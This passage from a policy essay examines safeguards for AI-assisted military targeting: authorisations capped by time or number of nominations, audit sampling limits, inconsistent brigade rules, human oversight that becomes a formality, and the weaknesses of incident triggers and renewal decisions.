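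An expiry date alone would trigger a review too late in a fast campaign. A 60-day authorisation would have outlasted the 38 days of heavy American strikes on Iran without a review. The authorisation could instead expire after 60 days or 2,000 nominations, whichever comes first. At that campaign's pace of about 340 targets a day, with one nomination per target, it would have reached the nomination limit in about six days.

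Even then, a clean review may not show that the error rate is low. Suppose auditors pick 60 approved targets at random and find no mistakes. The true error rate could still be almost 5%, because at that rate a sample of 60 would contain no mistakes about one time in twenty. At the same pace, a 5% error rate would mean 17 wrong targets every day. The auditors could check more files, but only by taking analysts from the queue.

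Local rules also differ from one unit to the next. One brigade may ask for a second authority when staff expect a single civilian death, while its neighbour does so only at five. If a nomination moves between them, the receiving brigade may think the nomination has passed a stricter check than it has. This is fairly easy to fix within a division, which can set a common minimum, let brigades add only stricter rules, and require each file to show which checks it has passed. Coalitions will find this harder, since no single commander can set the minimum for all members.

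A more serious objection is that thin rules make hasty use look respectable. A force that can produce an order, a signed log and a legal officer's answers will seem careful even if each check took six seconds. Without a framework, a commander who approved 80 targets in an hour would have no such records to use as a defence. Just Security warns that human oversight can become a "procedural formality", and The Cove concedes that an institution can get its procedures right while its officers stop thinking clearly about the recommendations they receive.

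Reporting and review triggers partly address this. An authorisation can end automatically when the model changes, when reviewers reject far fewer outputs or miss too many planted errors, or when a strike hits the wrong place. The House Armed Services Committee's subcommittee draft had a section on a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, through which one command could warn another, and a section on a framework for rapidly deploying AI models. If both became law, the Pentagon would be deploying new models faster while still building the system for reporting their faults.

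Triggers only work if someone notices a problem and reports it, though. An analyst who wrongly approves a house as a command post will not report an error, and the damage assessment may record a successful strike. Officers under pressure may also choose not to report, particularly if suspending the tool would halt an operation that their commander wants to continue. A trigger that ends an authorisation after a bad strike also cannot prevent the deaths from that strike.

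Renewal has a similar weakness. During a war, the officer deciding whether to renew a tool will hear from everyone who depends on it and from almost nobody it has harmed. The force may also have moved its analysts elsewhere by then, so that stopping would leave drone feeds unwatched. The officer will therefore probably renew it. Refusal is a real option only if the headquarters keeps enough trained people to work without the tool, which costs money every day but brings no benefit until an officer refuses a renewal.
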